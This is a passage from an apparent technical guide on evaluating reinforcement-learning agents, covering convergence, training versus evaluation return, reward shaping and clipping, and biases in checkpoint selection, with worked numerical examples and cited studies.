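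Runs that start learning late cause a different problem. When an agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal, its return may stay at zero until it gets there by chance. A string of zeros has no slope and no noise, so the slope test gives its strongest evidence of convergence when the agent has learned nothing. The curves of the failed PPO runs on pendulum-swingup can't alone show whether those runs were stuck for good or would have improved after 10 million steps. The delay can be long even in runs that succeed. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, learning started about a quarter of the way through the normal budget on average, according to the rule of Echevarrieta and colleagues.

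Researchers can measure the return of an untrained policy and describe any run still at that level as not having begun to learn, rather than as converged. If other runs of the same method improved much earlier, the flat one is probably stuck, and the researcher should count it as a failure of the method, because leaving it out would make the method look more reliable than it is. A plateau halfway up the curve, like the one in the invented run, is harder to recognize because the agent has clearly learned something. Only a longer run can show that the plateau is temporary, and only if the return improves before that run ends.

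Runs can also collapse after a plateau. Suppose the four extra returns in the invented run had been 300, 150, 120 and 100. Evaluation 3 would then also meet the condition for convergence, because the collapse raises the standard deviation from 19 to 171, which makes the allowance much larger. The complete rule would put the start of convergence at evaluation 8, because the low returns at the end also move the start of learning to the latest point the rule allows. Either way, the collapse falls inside the phase the rule labels convergence. The rule checks only that the return doesn't rise much further, so a separate check for drops is necessary.

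Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, saw such collapses while training language models on mathematics problems. One of their runs used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with other answers to the same question. It became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The instability coincided with a growing share of answers being cut off at the length limit. At their usual batch size, once that share reached 10 to 15%, performance typically deteriorated and did not recover unless someone intervened. A researcher who tracks a quantity like this may get a warning before the return falls. Without a warning sign to track, a researcher can say only that the run was stable up to the last step observed.

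### Predicting the plateau from part of the curve

When a run costs tens of thousands of GPU-hours, an extension may be unaffordable. Researchers can instead fit a curve that levels off to the data they have, and read the plateau from the formula. Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Two methods can have the same ceiling but differ in B and C_mid, so that one approaches it sooner. The fit applies to one model and one set of training data, so A is the ceiling for that combination and does not measure the best possible score.

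To get the data, Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 mathematics problems and had the model answer each 16 times every 100 training steps. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises quickly and less stable methods often level off too soon. They then tried many combinations of A and C_mid, found the best B for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

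In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and predicted the next 50,000. The later scores followed the prediction closely. The fit to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000. Three repeated runs of their recommended method, ScaleRL, gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

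These tests are less demanding than they sound, because both curves had visibly bent before the prediction began. According to the fitted values, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The larger model went from 90% to 98% over the predicted stretch. The results are good evidence that a run that is already levelling off will keep doing so, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict the ceiling while the curve is still climbing steeply.

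The formula gives a reason to doubt ceilings estimated early in training. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is approximately (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B, so a curve with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can look almost the same as one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint. With B = 1, a curve with a total gain of 0.6 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours has gained 0.029 after 500 GPU-hours, while one with a total gain of 0.3 and a midpoint of 5,000 has gained 0.027. Noise could easily hide that difference. After 100,000 GPU-hours, the two curves have gained 0.55 and 0.29.

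The choice of formula also affects the predicted ceiling. Khatri and colleagues tried a power law, R(C) = A − D / C^B, where D is a constant. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or every problem solved, when fitted to the large run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when fitted from 5,000 GPU-hours onwards. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times. This consistency may be partly due to the search procedure, which considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80 and so could not have returned a value as far off as 1.0.

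This kind of fit cannot predict a collapse because the formula only rises. Khatri and colleagues found that predictions held for stable methods, but several methods they compared broke down within a few thousand GPU-hours, and their starting method did so after about 3,500. To guard against a misleading fit, a researcher can repeat it with different starting points and hold back the latest data to check the prediction. If the estimated ceiling changes a lot between fits, the run is too short to determine it.

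More recently, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derived two formulas for learning curves from one mathematical model of training. One is an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. The other is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computation, and it has no ceiling. Both are local approximations, so a good fit to a limited stretch of training can't by itself establish that a plateau lies ahead. How reliably the fitted curves predicted later performance depended on the mix of training problems and on the subject of the test.

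Whether a run appears to have converged can depend on the choice of test. When Khatri and colleagues trained with small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stalled early while scores on the held-out problems, which resembled the training data, kept improving. Someone watching only the benchmarks would have concluded that the run had converged.

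## Why the return logged in training differs from the return at evaluation

Most training programs keep a running average of the agent's return as it learns. This average requires no extra episodes, so researchers often plot it as the learning curve. But it can be far from the trained policy's return on separate test episodes. The program may add up a different reward, the agent may still be exploring, some of the episodes may come from older policies, and the episodes may start or end differently from the test ones.

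A researcher can measure these effects by changing one thing at a time. The figures below are invented.

| What the researcher averages | Return | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Last 50 training episodes, shaped reward | 620 | |
| The same episodes, task reward only | 480 | −140 |
| New episodes with the latest policy, still exploring | 530 | +50 |
| The same policy without exploration | 700 | +170 |
| The same policy from the test's starting positions | 650 | −50 |

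The training average of 620 is close to the evaluation return of 650 only by coincidence. Another method with a different shaping bonus or more exploration could have the same training average and a very different evaluation return. The size of each effect can also depend on the order in which the changes are made, since exploration may lower the return more from some starting positions than from others.

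### Exploration

Exploration usually lowers the training return, because some of the random actions are mistakes. The drop is larger for policies that leave little room for error, so exploration can change which policy looks better.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal, minus 1 for each step, but scores 0 if it falls off a cliff. A route along the edge takes 12 steps, ten of them beside the cliff, and scores 88. A safer route takes 20 steps and scores 80. During training the agent picks a random action on 10% of its steps, and a quarter of the random actions beside the cliff take it over the edge. Its chance of falling is therefore 2.5% on each step beside the cliff, and its chance of surviving all ten is 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. Ignoring the few steps that random moves add, the edge route averages about 68 during training and the safe route still averages about 80. The safe route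 is therefore about 12 points better during training but 8 points worse when exploration is off.

Switching exploration off can also lower the return. Suppose two places in a corridor look identical to the agent and the goal lies between them. An agent that always turns left will never reach the goal from the left-hand place, whereas one that turns at random will get there eventually. PPO and SAC learn policies that assign probabilities to actions, and researchers can test such a policy by sampling its actions or by always taking the most likely one. These are two different policies, so a report should state which one the researchers tested.

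*Optimal Reward Shaping* (Özkaya and Gauger, 2026) reports a large gap between training and evaluation scores for a DQN agent trained for 10 million steps to park a simulated car between two others. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how close the car is to the right position, how straight it is and whether it is inside the parking lane. Any collision scores 0. During training, the moving average of the score levelled off at about 50. With the policy frozen and exploration switched off, the agent averaged 95.6 over 1,000 test games.

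Özkaya and Gauger attribute the gap to exploration, but they didn't test its effect separately. The shaped reward probably doesn't explain the gap, because both figures appear to use the same score. The starting positions also changed. In training, 40% of episodes began at the border of the parking lane and 10% inside the parking space, while every test game began on the road. Starting closer to the space should make parking easier, but it also puts the car next to obstacles, so it could raise or lower the average score.

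There is another reason to doubt that exploration explains the whole gap. By the second half of training at the latest, the agent chose only 1 to 5% of its actions at random, and one action moves the car at most 10 pixels, a twentieth of its length. Such moves could still cause collisions in a tight space, but nobody has shown that they cause a 45-point drop. Testing the frozen policy from the road with exploration switched back on would show whether they do.

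### Averages over older policies

A training average usually covers many episodes, and the agent's policy changes while it collects them. The average therefore understates the return of an improving agent and overstates the return of one whose performance has just collapsed. For example, if the return rises by 4 points per episode, the mean of the last 50 episodes is about 98 points below the return of the latest policy.

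The average can include returns from many policies. If it covers 50 episodes of 1,000 steps each, an agent that updates its policy every 2,000 steps would make 25 updates over those 50,000 steps.

In the experiments by Echevarrieta and colleagues described in the previous section, five separate test episodes gave a more accurate estimate of a policy's return than the last 50 training episodes did. Using more or fewer training episodes didn't close the gap. In Lunar Lander and Swimmer, using more sometimes increased the error, probably because the extra episodes came from earlier policies that were less like the current one.

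Echevarrieta and colleagues give several reasons for the difference in accuracy. Besides mixing policies, the training estimates include exploration, and each policy's episodes start from different states. Their separate tests used the same starting states every time, so a policy couldn't look better just because it drew easier ones. They also suggest that training estimates may be biased because the agent learns from the same episodes used to score it. If an action succeeds by luck, the update makes the agent more likely to repeat it, and the same lucky return would push the estimate too high. Their experiments didn't measure this effect separately.

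Training estimates also smooth out peaks and drops in performance, so a researcher who uses them to choose which saved policy to keep may miss the best one.

### Different starts and endings

Training programs often change episodes to make them easier to learn from, which can raise or lower the average return. Starting some episodes near the goal usually raises it, while ending an episode at the first mistake usually lowers it. In Atari games, for instance, some programs end a training episode whenever the player loses a life. An agent that scores 400 points per life then has a training return of 400, but it scores 1,200 in a complete game with three lives.

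Averages over finished episodes can also be too low early in a run. Suppose a walking robot falls after 100 steps in half its episodes and survives all 1,000 steps in the other half, earning 1 point per step. Its expected return is 550. If several copies of the simulation start together, only the episodes that end in a fall have finished after 500 steps, so the logged average is 100. The error shrinks as the longer episodes finish, but it can recur whenever the program averages over a short period.

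Test episodes may also come from a different set of tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. At its best, the model answered 20 to 22% of the training questions exactly right, but its best final test scores in the longest runs were 31 to 35%. The training questions came from MuSiQue, a difficult collection of questions that require combining several facts, while the test score was an average over seven collections, including easier ones. The model also sampled its answers at random in training but always chose the most likely next word in the tests.

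### Clipped and rescaled rewards

Some programs change the reward before the agent learns from it. DQN clipped every Atari reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. Clipping lowers the return if a task has large positive rewards and raises it if the task has large penalties. It can also change which policy has the higher return.

In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points, an energy pill 50, and the four ghosts 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. A player who eats 100 dots scores 1,000 points, and one who eats 60 dots, a pill and all four ghosts scores 3,650. Clipping makes every item worth 1 point, so the first player earns 100 and the second only 65. An agent that learns from clipped rewards has no reason to prefer a ghost to a dot. Clipping therefore changes the logged return and can also make the agent play worse by the real score.

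Dividing all rewards by a fixed number divides every return by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking, because its effect on the return grows with episode length. If the program adds 1 point per step, an episode of 1,000 steps gains 900 more points than an episode of 100 steps.

Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary, and this estimate changes as the agent learns. If an agent's return rises from 100 to 400 while the divisor rises from 50 to 200, the rescaled return is 2 at both points, so a fourfold improvement looks like a plateau. Two agents also usually have different divisors, so their rescaled returns aren't comparable. The simplest remedy is to record the task reward before the program clips or rescales it.

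### Potential-based shaping

When an agent rarely earns any task reward R, designers often add a bonus F that guides it towards success. The agent then learns from the shaped reward R + F, but researchers usually care only about R.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that doesn't change which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising that state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

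F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the agent uses for learning. Moving to a much more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent roughly what it gained.

Consider an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens for every state between the start and the end, which leaves

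γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode starts. For a given start, shaping therefore adds the same constant to every policy's discounted return and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. When starting states vary, the constant is minus their average potential, as Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. A comparison of two policies' shaped returns is therefore fair only if both face the same mix of starting states.

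However, training programs usually log the undiscounted sum, in which the potentials don't cancel completely. Each state between the start and the end contributes γΦ from the step that reaches it and −Φ from the step that leaves it. With a final potential of zero, the bonuses add up to

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_{T−1})].

The extra term depends on the path, so it can change the ranking. It raises the total for long episodes when the potentials are negative and lowers it when they are positive.

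Suppose a robot in a corridor receives −1 for every step until it reaches a goal three steps away. Its designer sets the potential to −10 times the distance to the goal, so the start has a potential of −30, and uses γ = 0.9. One policy walks straight to the goal, while another first steps in the wrong direction and so needs five steps.

| | Direct route, 3 steps | Detour, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Task return, discounted | −2.71 | −4.10 |
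| Shaped return, discounted | 27.29 | 25.90 |
| Task return, undiscounted | −3 | −5 |
| Shaped return, undiscounted | 30 | 35 |

Shaping raises both discounted returns by 30, so the direct route still leads by 1.39 points. In the undiscounted sum, the bonuses add 33 points to the direct route and 40 to the detour. This makes the detour look better, although its task return is lower with or without discounting.

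The error can be much larger in long episodes, even when γ is close to 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot starts 20 steps from the goal, where the potential is −200. If it stands still, each step earns a bonus of 0.99 × (−200) + 200 = 2 points and costs 1 point of task reward. By the 1,000-step time limit, its undiscounted shaped return is 1,000, while a robot that walks straight to the goal gets 199. The discounted shaped returns rank the two correctly, at about 100 for standing still and 182 for walking. An agent that maximises the discounted return has no incentive to stand still, so the learning algorithm may be working well even though the logged return is misleading.

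The guarantee also depends on how episodes end. If an agent can crash after ten steps in a state with a potential of 50, and nobody sets that potential to zero, the crash adds 0.99¹⁰ × 50, or about 45 points, to its discounted return. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping methods, warns that this can happen when a program learns the potential from data, because nothing then automatically sets the final potential to zero. A time limit causes a similar problem. In the example of the motionless robot, the leftover term is negligible after 1,000 steps because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is almost zero, but it would matter after 20 steps.

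Some methods revise the potential during training. The terms still cancel if each step uses the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. The episode's shaped return then equals its unshaped return minus the starting state's potential when the episode began. Revising that potential can therefore raise or lower the shaped learning curve even if the policy hasn't changed.

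A bonus that leaves the best policies unchanged, as the theorem guarantees, can still speed up or slow down learning. For an agent that keeps a table of estimated returns, Wiewiora (2003) showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the estimates at the potential, Φ, instead of zero. The potential can therefore give the agent a useful first guess or a poor one that it has to unlearn. For neural networks, Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well agents learned, although in theory the constant does not affect which policies are best.

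### Bonuses that change the task

Other kinds of bonus can make a worse policy earn a higher return, even with discounting. Suppose a robot three steps from a goal earns 10 points for reaching it and a bonus of 1 point whenever it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away. If it walks to the goal, it earns 13 points, 10 of them from the task. If it steps back and forth for 100 steps, it collects 50 bonuses and never reaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, the discounted returns are about 13 and 32, so the agent has an incentive to step back and forth. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted points for every step away from the goal.

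Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress, but it rode in circles to collect the reward again and again. Özkaya and Gauger describe something similar in the parking task. One of their bonuses rewards the agent on every step for the part of the car inside the parking lane. With badly chosen weights, the car entered the lane and jittered there, and its shaped return kept growing even though it didn't straighten up or finish parking.

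A bonus without the theorem's guarantee can still be useful. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, add a bonus for actions that were more common in the agent's best past episodes than in its recent behaviour. With this bonus, PPO scored higher than its published results in 36 of 49 Atari games. But they note that the theorem doesn't cover their bonus, and they calculate how much task return it could cost. If the bonus stays constant, the policy that is best under the shaped reward can lose at most

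4βm / (1 − γ)

of discounted task return, where β is the strength of the bonus and m is the average size of the task reward per step. An agent that earns m on every step has a discounted return of m / (1 − γ), so the limit is 4β times that return. With β = 0.05, for example, the possible loss is 20%. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller or zero. Pham and colleagues also reduce the bonus to zero during training. The agent then learns from the task reward alone, but the earlier updates remain in its policy.

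The search-agent study shows how a small change to the reward can make training curves misleading. Jayadas and colleagues trained the same model with three rewards. The strictest gives 1 point for an answer that matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The second gives partial credit for words the answer shares with the reference. The third does the same but gives 0.1 points to an answer that shares no words if it has the right format. The table shows the highest values from the longest run with each reward. All three runs used the same random seed.

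| Reward | Training reward | Exact answers in training | Exact answers in final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.216 | 21.6% | 31.8% |
| Partial credit | 0.314 | 21.9% | 35.2% |
| Partial credit, with 0.1 for format | 0.358 | 20.5% | 30.9% |

The model with the format bonus reached the highest training reward but the lowest rate of exact answers, both in training and in the final tests. The bonus gives the model points for wrong answers if they are well formed. The effect was already visible at the first measurement, when all three models answered between 4.5 and 4.8% of the questions exactly right but had average rewards of 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. The two rewards with partial credit differ by 0.041, which suggests that about 41% of the answers earned 0.1 points for format alone.

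These results don't show that the format bonus makes the model worse, because the rates of exact answers in training differ by only 1.4 percentage points and the table covers one seed. Over three seeds and an equal number of training steps, the two models with partial credit averaged 30.7% with the format bonus and 30.5% without it in the final tests, while the model trained only on exact matches averaged 27.1%. That model also happened to have the lowest training reward, but by a much larger margin, and the other two differed clearly in training reward despite their nearly equal test results. Jayadas and colleagues therefore rank the reward functions by exact answers in the final tests.

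### What a plateau in the shaped return shows

If the shaped return has converged, in the sense of the previous section, the agent has stopped getting better at earning the shaped reward under training conditions. The discounted task return is guaranteed to level off when the discounted shaped return does if the bonus is fixed and potential-based, the final potential is zero and the mix of starting states stays the same, because the two returns then differ by a constant. Even then, the undiscounted score that a paper reports may still be changing.

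With any other bonus, the shaped return can stay flat while the task return rises, falls or stays at zero. An agent that circles to collect bonuses can have a stable shaped return without ever reaching the goal. An agent can also gain 20 points of bonus while losing 20 points of task reward, which leaves the shaped return unchanged. And if bonuses make up most of the shaped return, an improvement in task return may be too small to notice. A gain of 10 points would double a task return of 10 but raise a shaped return of 1,000 by only 1%.

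The training return can also rise while an agent's preferred actions stay the same, because many agents explore less as training goes on. Suppose an agent succeeds only if it makes no random move during ten critical steps. Its success rate is 35% when it explores on 10% of its steps and 90% when it explores on 1%. The training curve would rise steadily, although the agent would have succeeded 100% of the time throughout if tested without exploration.

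A fading bonus can have the same effect. Under Pham and colleagues' formulas, the bonus averaged over an agent's own recent mix of actions is never positive, because the penalties for actions it overuses outweigh the bonuses for the others. The shaped return is therefore slightly below the task return and rises towards it as the bonus fades, whether or not the agent improves.

A separate curve of task return, from test episodes without exploration, avoids these problems. The shaped curve still helps diagnose failures. If the shaped return rises and the task return doesn't, the agent is learning, but the bonus is probably rewarding behavior that doesn't help with the task. If neither rises, the cause may be the learning algorithm, its settings or too little exploration.

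### What to record, and when training return is enough

Bahrpeyma recommends judging a shaped agent by the task reward alone, and comparing its shaped return with its task return throughout training, because a single test at the end can't show when the two begin to diverge. He also suggests recording the task reward and the bonus separately, particularly when a program rescales their sum, because rescaling can change how much each part influences learning. This takes little extra work, since the program already calculates both.

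For bonuses that change during training, Bahrpeyma recommends including runs with the bonus frozen. If those runs do equally well, the changes weren't responsible for the improvement. The review also recommends checking whether the agent can exploit the bonus by going in circles or by ending an episode in a particular state, and testing how much harm a deliberately misleading bonus does. These recommendations follow from the theory and from known failures, but the review doesn't test whether following them leads to more reliable conclusions.

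Some applications have no task reward to record. When developers train a language model to please people, they often replace the reward with a second model's predictions of which answers people would prefer. The theorem about potentials doesn't apply here, because there is no original reward to preserve. The predictions may also become less accurate as training changes the language model's answers. Bahrpeyma recommends evaluating the model with human judgements or another test that plays no part in training.

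Recording the task reward separately from the reward used for training corrects only for shaping, clipping and rescaling. The average return logged in training still includes exploratory actions, older policies and the training program's own starting positions, so comparing final policies also requires separate test episodes.

For an agent that learns while deployed, however, like the one at the water treatment plant, the training return is the right measure. It should still include only task reward, because the operator gains nothing from a shaping bonus, and it should come from situations the plant faces.

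Training return may also be the only practical measure when separate tests are expensive, as they can be for a physical robot. A researcher can then make it more informative by recording the task reward, reporting how much the agent was exploring, and averaging over as few old episodes as the noise allows. If two agents explore by different amounts, their training returns still won't show which has the better policy. Turning off exploration and learning for a short period at the end of training would give both agents the same test.

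## Which version of the trained agent should be scored

An agent's return can fall as well as rise during training, so two researchers can correctly report very different scores from the same run if they test policies from different points in it. Each update relies on a limited, noisy sample of experience and can make the agent worse. The agent then uses the weaker policy to collect data for the next update, so its return can take a long time to recover.

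### Four rules for scoring a run

Suppose a run produces ten policies with expected returns of 0, 200, 500, 700, 400, 900, 800, 600, 850 and 600. The table defines four common rules and applies them to this run. For simplicity, the example excludes exploration and random variation between episodes.

| Rule | What the researcher reports | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Last policy | The policy in use when training stops | Policy 10, return 600 |
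| Best by training return | The policy with the highest mean over the latest κ training episodes at that point | Policy 8, return 600 |
| Best by validation | Of the policies tested at regular intervals, the one with the highest mean over κ separate episodes | Policy 9, return 850 |
| Average of the last k checkpoints | The mean evaluation return of the last k saved policies | 683, no policy chosen |

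In the second row, the training episodes come equally from the latest three policies. Their average return peaks at policy 8, after the policy's own return has dropped, because the average still includes episodes from policies 6 and 7. In the third row, the researcher tests only odd-numbered policies and so misses the best one, policy 6. The last row uses k = 3.

The software library Stable-Baselines3 returns the last policy by default and offers validation as an option. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that two other libraries, Sample Factory and RL Games, select a policy by its training return. Researchers who accept a library's default therefore adopt its selection rule, perhaps without knowing it.

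### Degradation, accuracy and efficiency

To compare the first three rules, Echevarrieta and colleagues defined three measures, each between 0 and 1. Degradation describes how far the return has fallen from its peak by the time training stops:

degradation = (best − last) / (best − the lower of last and mean)

Here "best" and "mean" are the highest and average expected returns of all policies so far, and "last" is the expected return of the latest policy. Degradation is 0 if the last policy is the best and 1 if its expected return is no better than the mean. In the example, the mean is 555, so degradation is (900 − 600) / (900 − 555) = 0.87.

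Selection accuracy compares the chosen policy with the best and worst policies of the run:

accuracy = (chosen − worst) / (best − worst)

The last policy has an accuracy of 600 / 900 = 0.67, and the validated policy has an accuracy of 850 / 900 = 0.94. Validation takes time that the agent could have spent training, so Echevarrieta and colleagues compare the validated policy with the best one that training could have reached in that time. If two more updates would have produced a policy with a return of 1,000, the accuracy of validation falls to 850 / 1,000 = 0.85.

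A very poor early policy can make later policies look more accurate. If the first policy in the example had a return of −900 instead of 0, the last policy's accuracy would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, although its return would still be 300 points below the best.

Selection efficiency is the fraction of training that was needed to reach the chosen policy's return for the first time:

efficiency = (first update with a return at least as high as the chosen policy's) / (total updates)

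Policy 4 already had a return of 700, so reporting the last policy, which has a return of 600, gives an efficiency of 0.4. Reporting the validated policy gives an efficiency of 0.6. Low efficiency can result from choosing a poor policy to report or from training long after the agent has stopped improving.

### How the rules performed on seven control tasks

Echevarrieta and colleagues applied these measures to the PPO runs described earlier (30 seeds on each of seven tasks), with the 500-episode averages as the reference. Selection by training return again used the latest 50 episodes, and validation used five episodes per tested policy. They chose these settings for having the highest accuracy on the same runs, which may slightly favour both rules over keeping the last policy.

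Median degradation ranged from 0.02 in Lunar Lander to 0.44 in Walker2d and was generally higher in the more complex simulations. The table shows how often one rule chose a better policy than another, leaving out ties. Each case is one possible stopping point in one run.

| Comparison | Degradation below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
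| Validation beats training return | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training return beats last policy | 44% | 61% | 80% |

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because, when degradation is at least 0.75, the last policy is close to the run's average or below it, and almost any sensible choice will beat it. When degradation is low, the last policy is already near the best, so choosing another gains little. Across all tasks and phases of training, validation won about 66% of its comparisons, tied 8%, and chose the worse policy in about a quarter. Neighbouring stopping points in one run also share most of their policies, so these percentages rest on fewer independent results than there are cases.

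A method can win often but only by small margins. Echevarrieta and colleagues divided each run into the three phases described earlier, which gives 21 combinations of task and phase. Validation had a median accuracy of at least 0.75 in all 21, and each of the simpler rules did in 20. Both simpler rules fell short only in the first phase of Ant, before the agent had begun to improve steadily, and few researchers would stop training there. However, an accuracy of 0.75 can still mean that the chosen policy falls short of the best one by a quarter of the range between the worst and best policies, and a median over 30 runs can be high even if a few of the choices were very bad.

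The rules differed more in efficiency. Median efficiency was at least 0.75 in 19 of the 21 combinations for validation, 12 for training return and six for the last policy. Some of the low values come from long runs rather than poor choices, notably in Hopper, where the return usually levelled off early.

The choice of rule can also affect which runs a researcher continues. In a preliminary experiment, Echevarrieta and colleagues started with 30 runs and repeatedly dropped the worse half to save computation. When they judged the runs by the last policy or by training return instead of by validation, more of the computing budget went to runs with poor returns.

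### The cost of validation

In these experiments, validation could use about 20% as much computation as learning. Before each test, the program estimated how much computation five more episodes would take and skipped the test if they would push validation over this limit. In Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, where episodes take little computation to simulate, it could test almost every policy. In the more complex tasks it tested fewer, at irregular intervals.

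With a fixed limit on testing, using more episodes per test means running fewer tests. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that using many episodes could lower accuracy, because good policies appeared and were lost between tests. The default test schedule in Stable-Baselines3 also missed good policies in Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, where training is short and more frequent tests would have required little extra computation.

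These results all come from PPO on tasks with continuous actions. Echevarrieta and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that the benefit of validation depends on how much the return degrades rather than on which algorithm causes it, so other methods with similar degradation should show similar results. Methods that reuse stored data, such as SAC, may update the policy many more times in the same number of environment steps, and a 20% limit would then cover a smaller share of the policies.

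### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Choosing a checkpoint by its validation score is sensible, but the winning score tends to overestimate the checkpoint's quality. Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints, each with an expected return of 500. Returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 100, so the mean of five episodes has a standard error of 100 / √5, or about 45 points. Some of the 100 means will be far above 500 by luck, and the researcher picks the highest, which overstates that checkpoint's expected return.

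For N equally good checkpoints with n test episodes each, the highest mean is too high by about

m × σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation between episodes and m is the expected value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, m is 2.51, so the bias is 2.51 × 44.7, or about 112 points. The researcher would report a return of about 612 for a policy worth 500. The table gives the bias for other numbers of checkpoints and episodes.

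| Checkpoints | 5 episodes each | 50 episodes each | 500 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 22 | 7 |
| 20 | 84 | 26 | 8 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 | 11 |

This bias doesn't cancel out when both methods in a comparison report their best checkpoint. If two methods are equally good but one has 100 checkpoints and the other has ten, testing each checkpoint on five episodes gives the first method a 43-point advantage. The bias also favours agents whose returns vary more. If one method's returns have a standard deviation of 200 instead of 100, its bias doubles to 224 points.

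In practice, checkpoints differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 45 points, the same as the standard error of each test. The top score among 100 checkpoints will then be about 159 points above the average, and on average half of that lead will be real. The bias may also be smaller if every checkpoint is tested from the same starting states, because an easy set of states raises all the scores together.

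Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of the best checkpoint's lead over the final one remains on new test items. They studied 75 training runs in which language models learned from worked examples rather than rewards. They chose each run's most accurate checkpoint using half of the test items, then compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate on the items used to choose it but only 0.05 points more accurate on the others, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck. The result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where returns can collapse and the last checkpoint is a riskier choice.

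Scoring each run by its best checkpoint can also change how methods rank. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for controlling a simulated humanoid robot, with about 20 checkpoints per run and 100 episodes per checkpoint. On a plate-moving task, with three training runs per method, ACT had the highest average peak, but Diffusion Policy had the highest average over the last five checkpoints. Both methods imitate human demonstrations, but picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates results for reinforcement-learning agents too. If all 20 checkpoints had a true success rate of 50%, the best would appear to succeed about 59% of the time by chance. Depending on the method, the peak was on average 5.5 to 13.6 points above the mean of the last five checkpoints, though part of that gap was a real decline late in training.

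Published scores have included this bias. *CURL*, an Atari method for the 100,000-step budget, reported the best of ten evaluations during training, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). This gave it an advantage over methods tested once at the end of training.

Small tests make the problem worse. Verma describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on a test of 36 items but 55.6% in a later evaluation. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports scores between 14 and 19 out of 19 for checkpoints from two reinforcement-learning runs, and the developers released a top-scoring checkpoint from each run. Several neighbouring checkpoints also scored at least 18, which suggests that the good results were not just luck. Even so, a score used to choose a model is likely to overstate how good the model is.

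### Testing the chosen checkpoint again

The remedy is to choose a checkpoint with one set of episodes and score it with another. Machado and colleagues recommend a second, independent evaluation for this reason. In the example with 100 equal checkpoints, the researcher has already used 500 episodes to choose a checkpoint. Another 100 episodes with the chosen policy would give an estimate of 500 points on average, with a standard error of 10 points. The new episodes should have new starting states, because the old ones may have favored the chosen checkpoint.

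A second test of the chosen checkpoint corrects its score but doesn't undo a bad choice. If five episodes are too few to tell good checkpoints from mediocre ones, the researcher may pick a mediocre one, and the second test will show its true quality.

Some recent studies of language models use one set of data to choose a version of the model and another to score it. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared six versions of a model on 150 development items, chose the one saved after 100 training iterations, and then scored it on 945 other items. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) trained models to carry out command-line tasks. For every method, it kept the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and used the benchmark, Terminal-Bench, only for the final scores.

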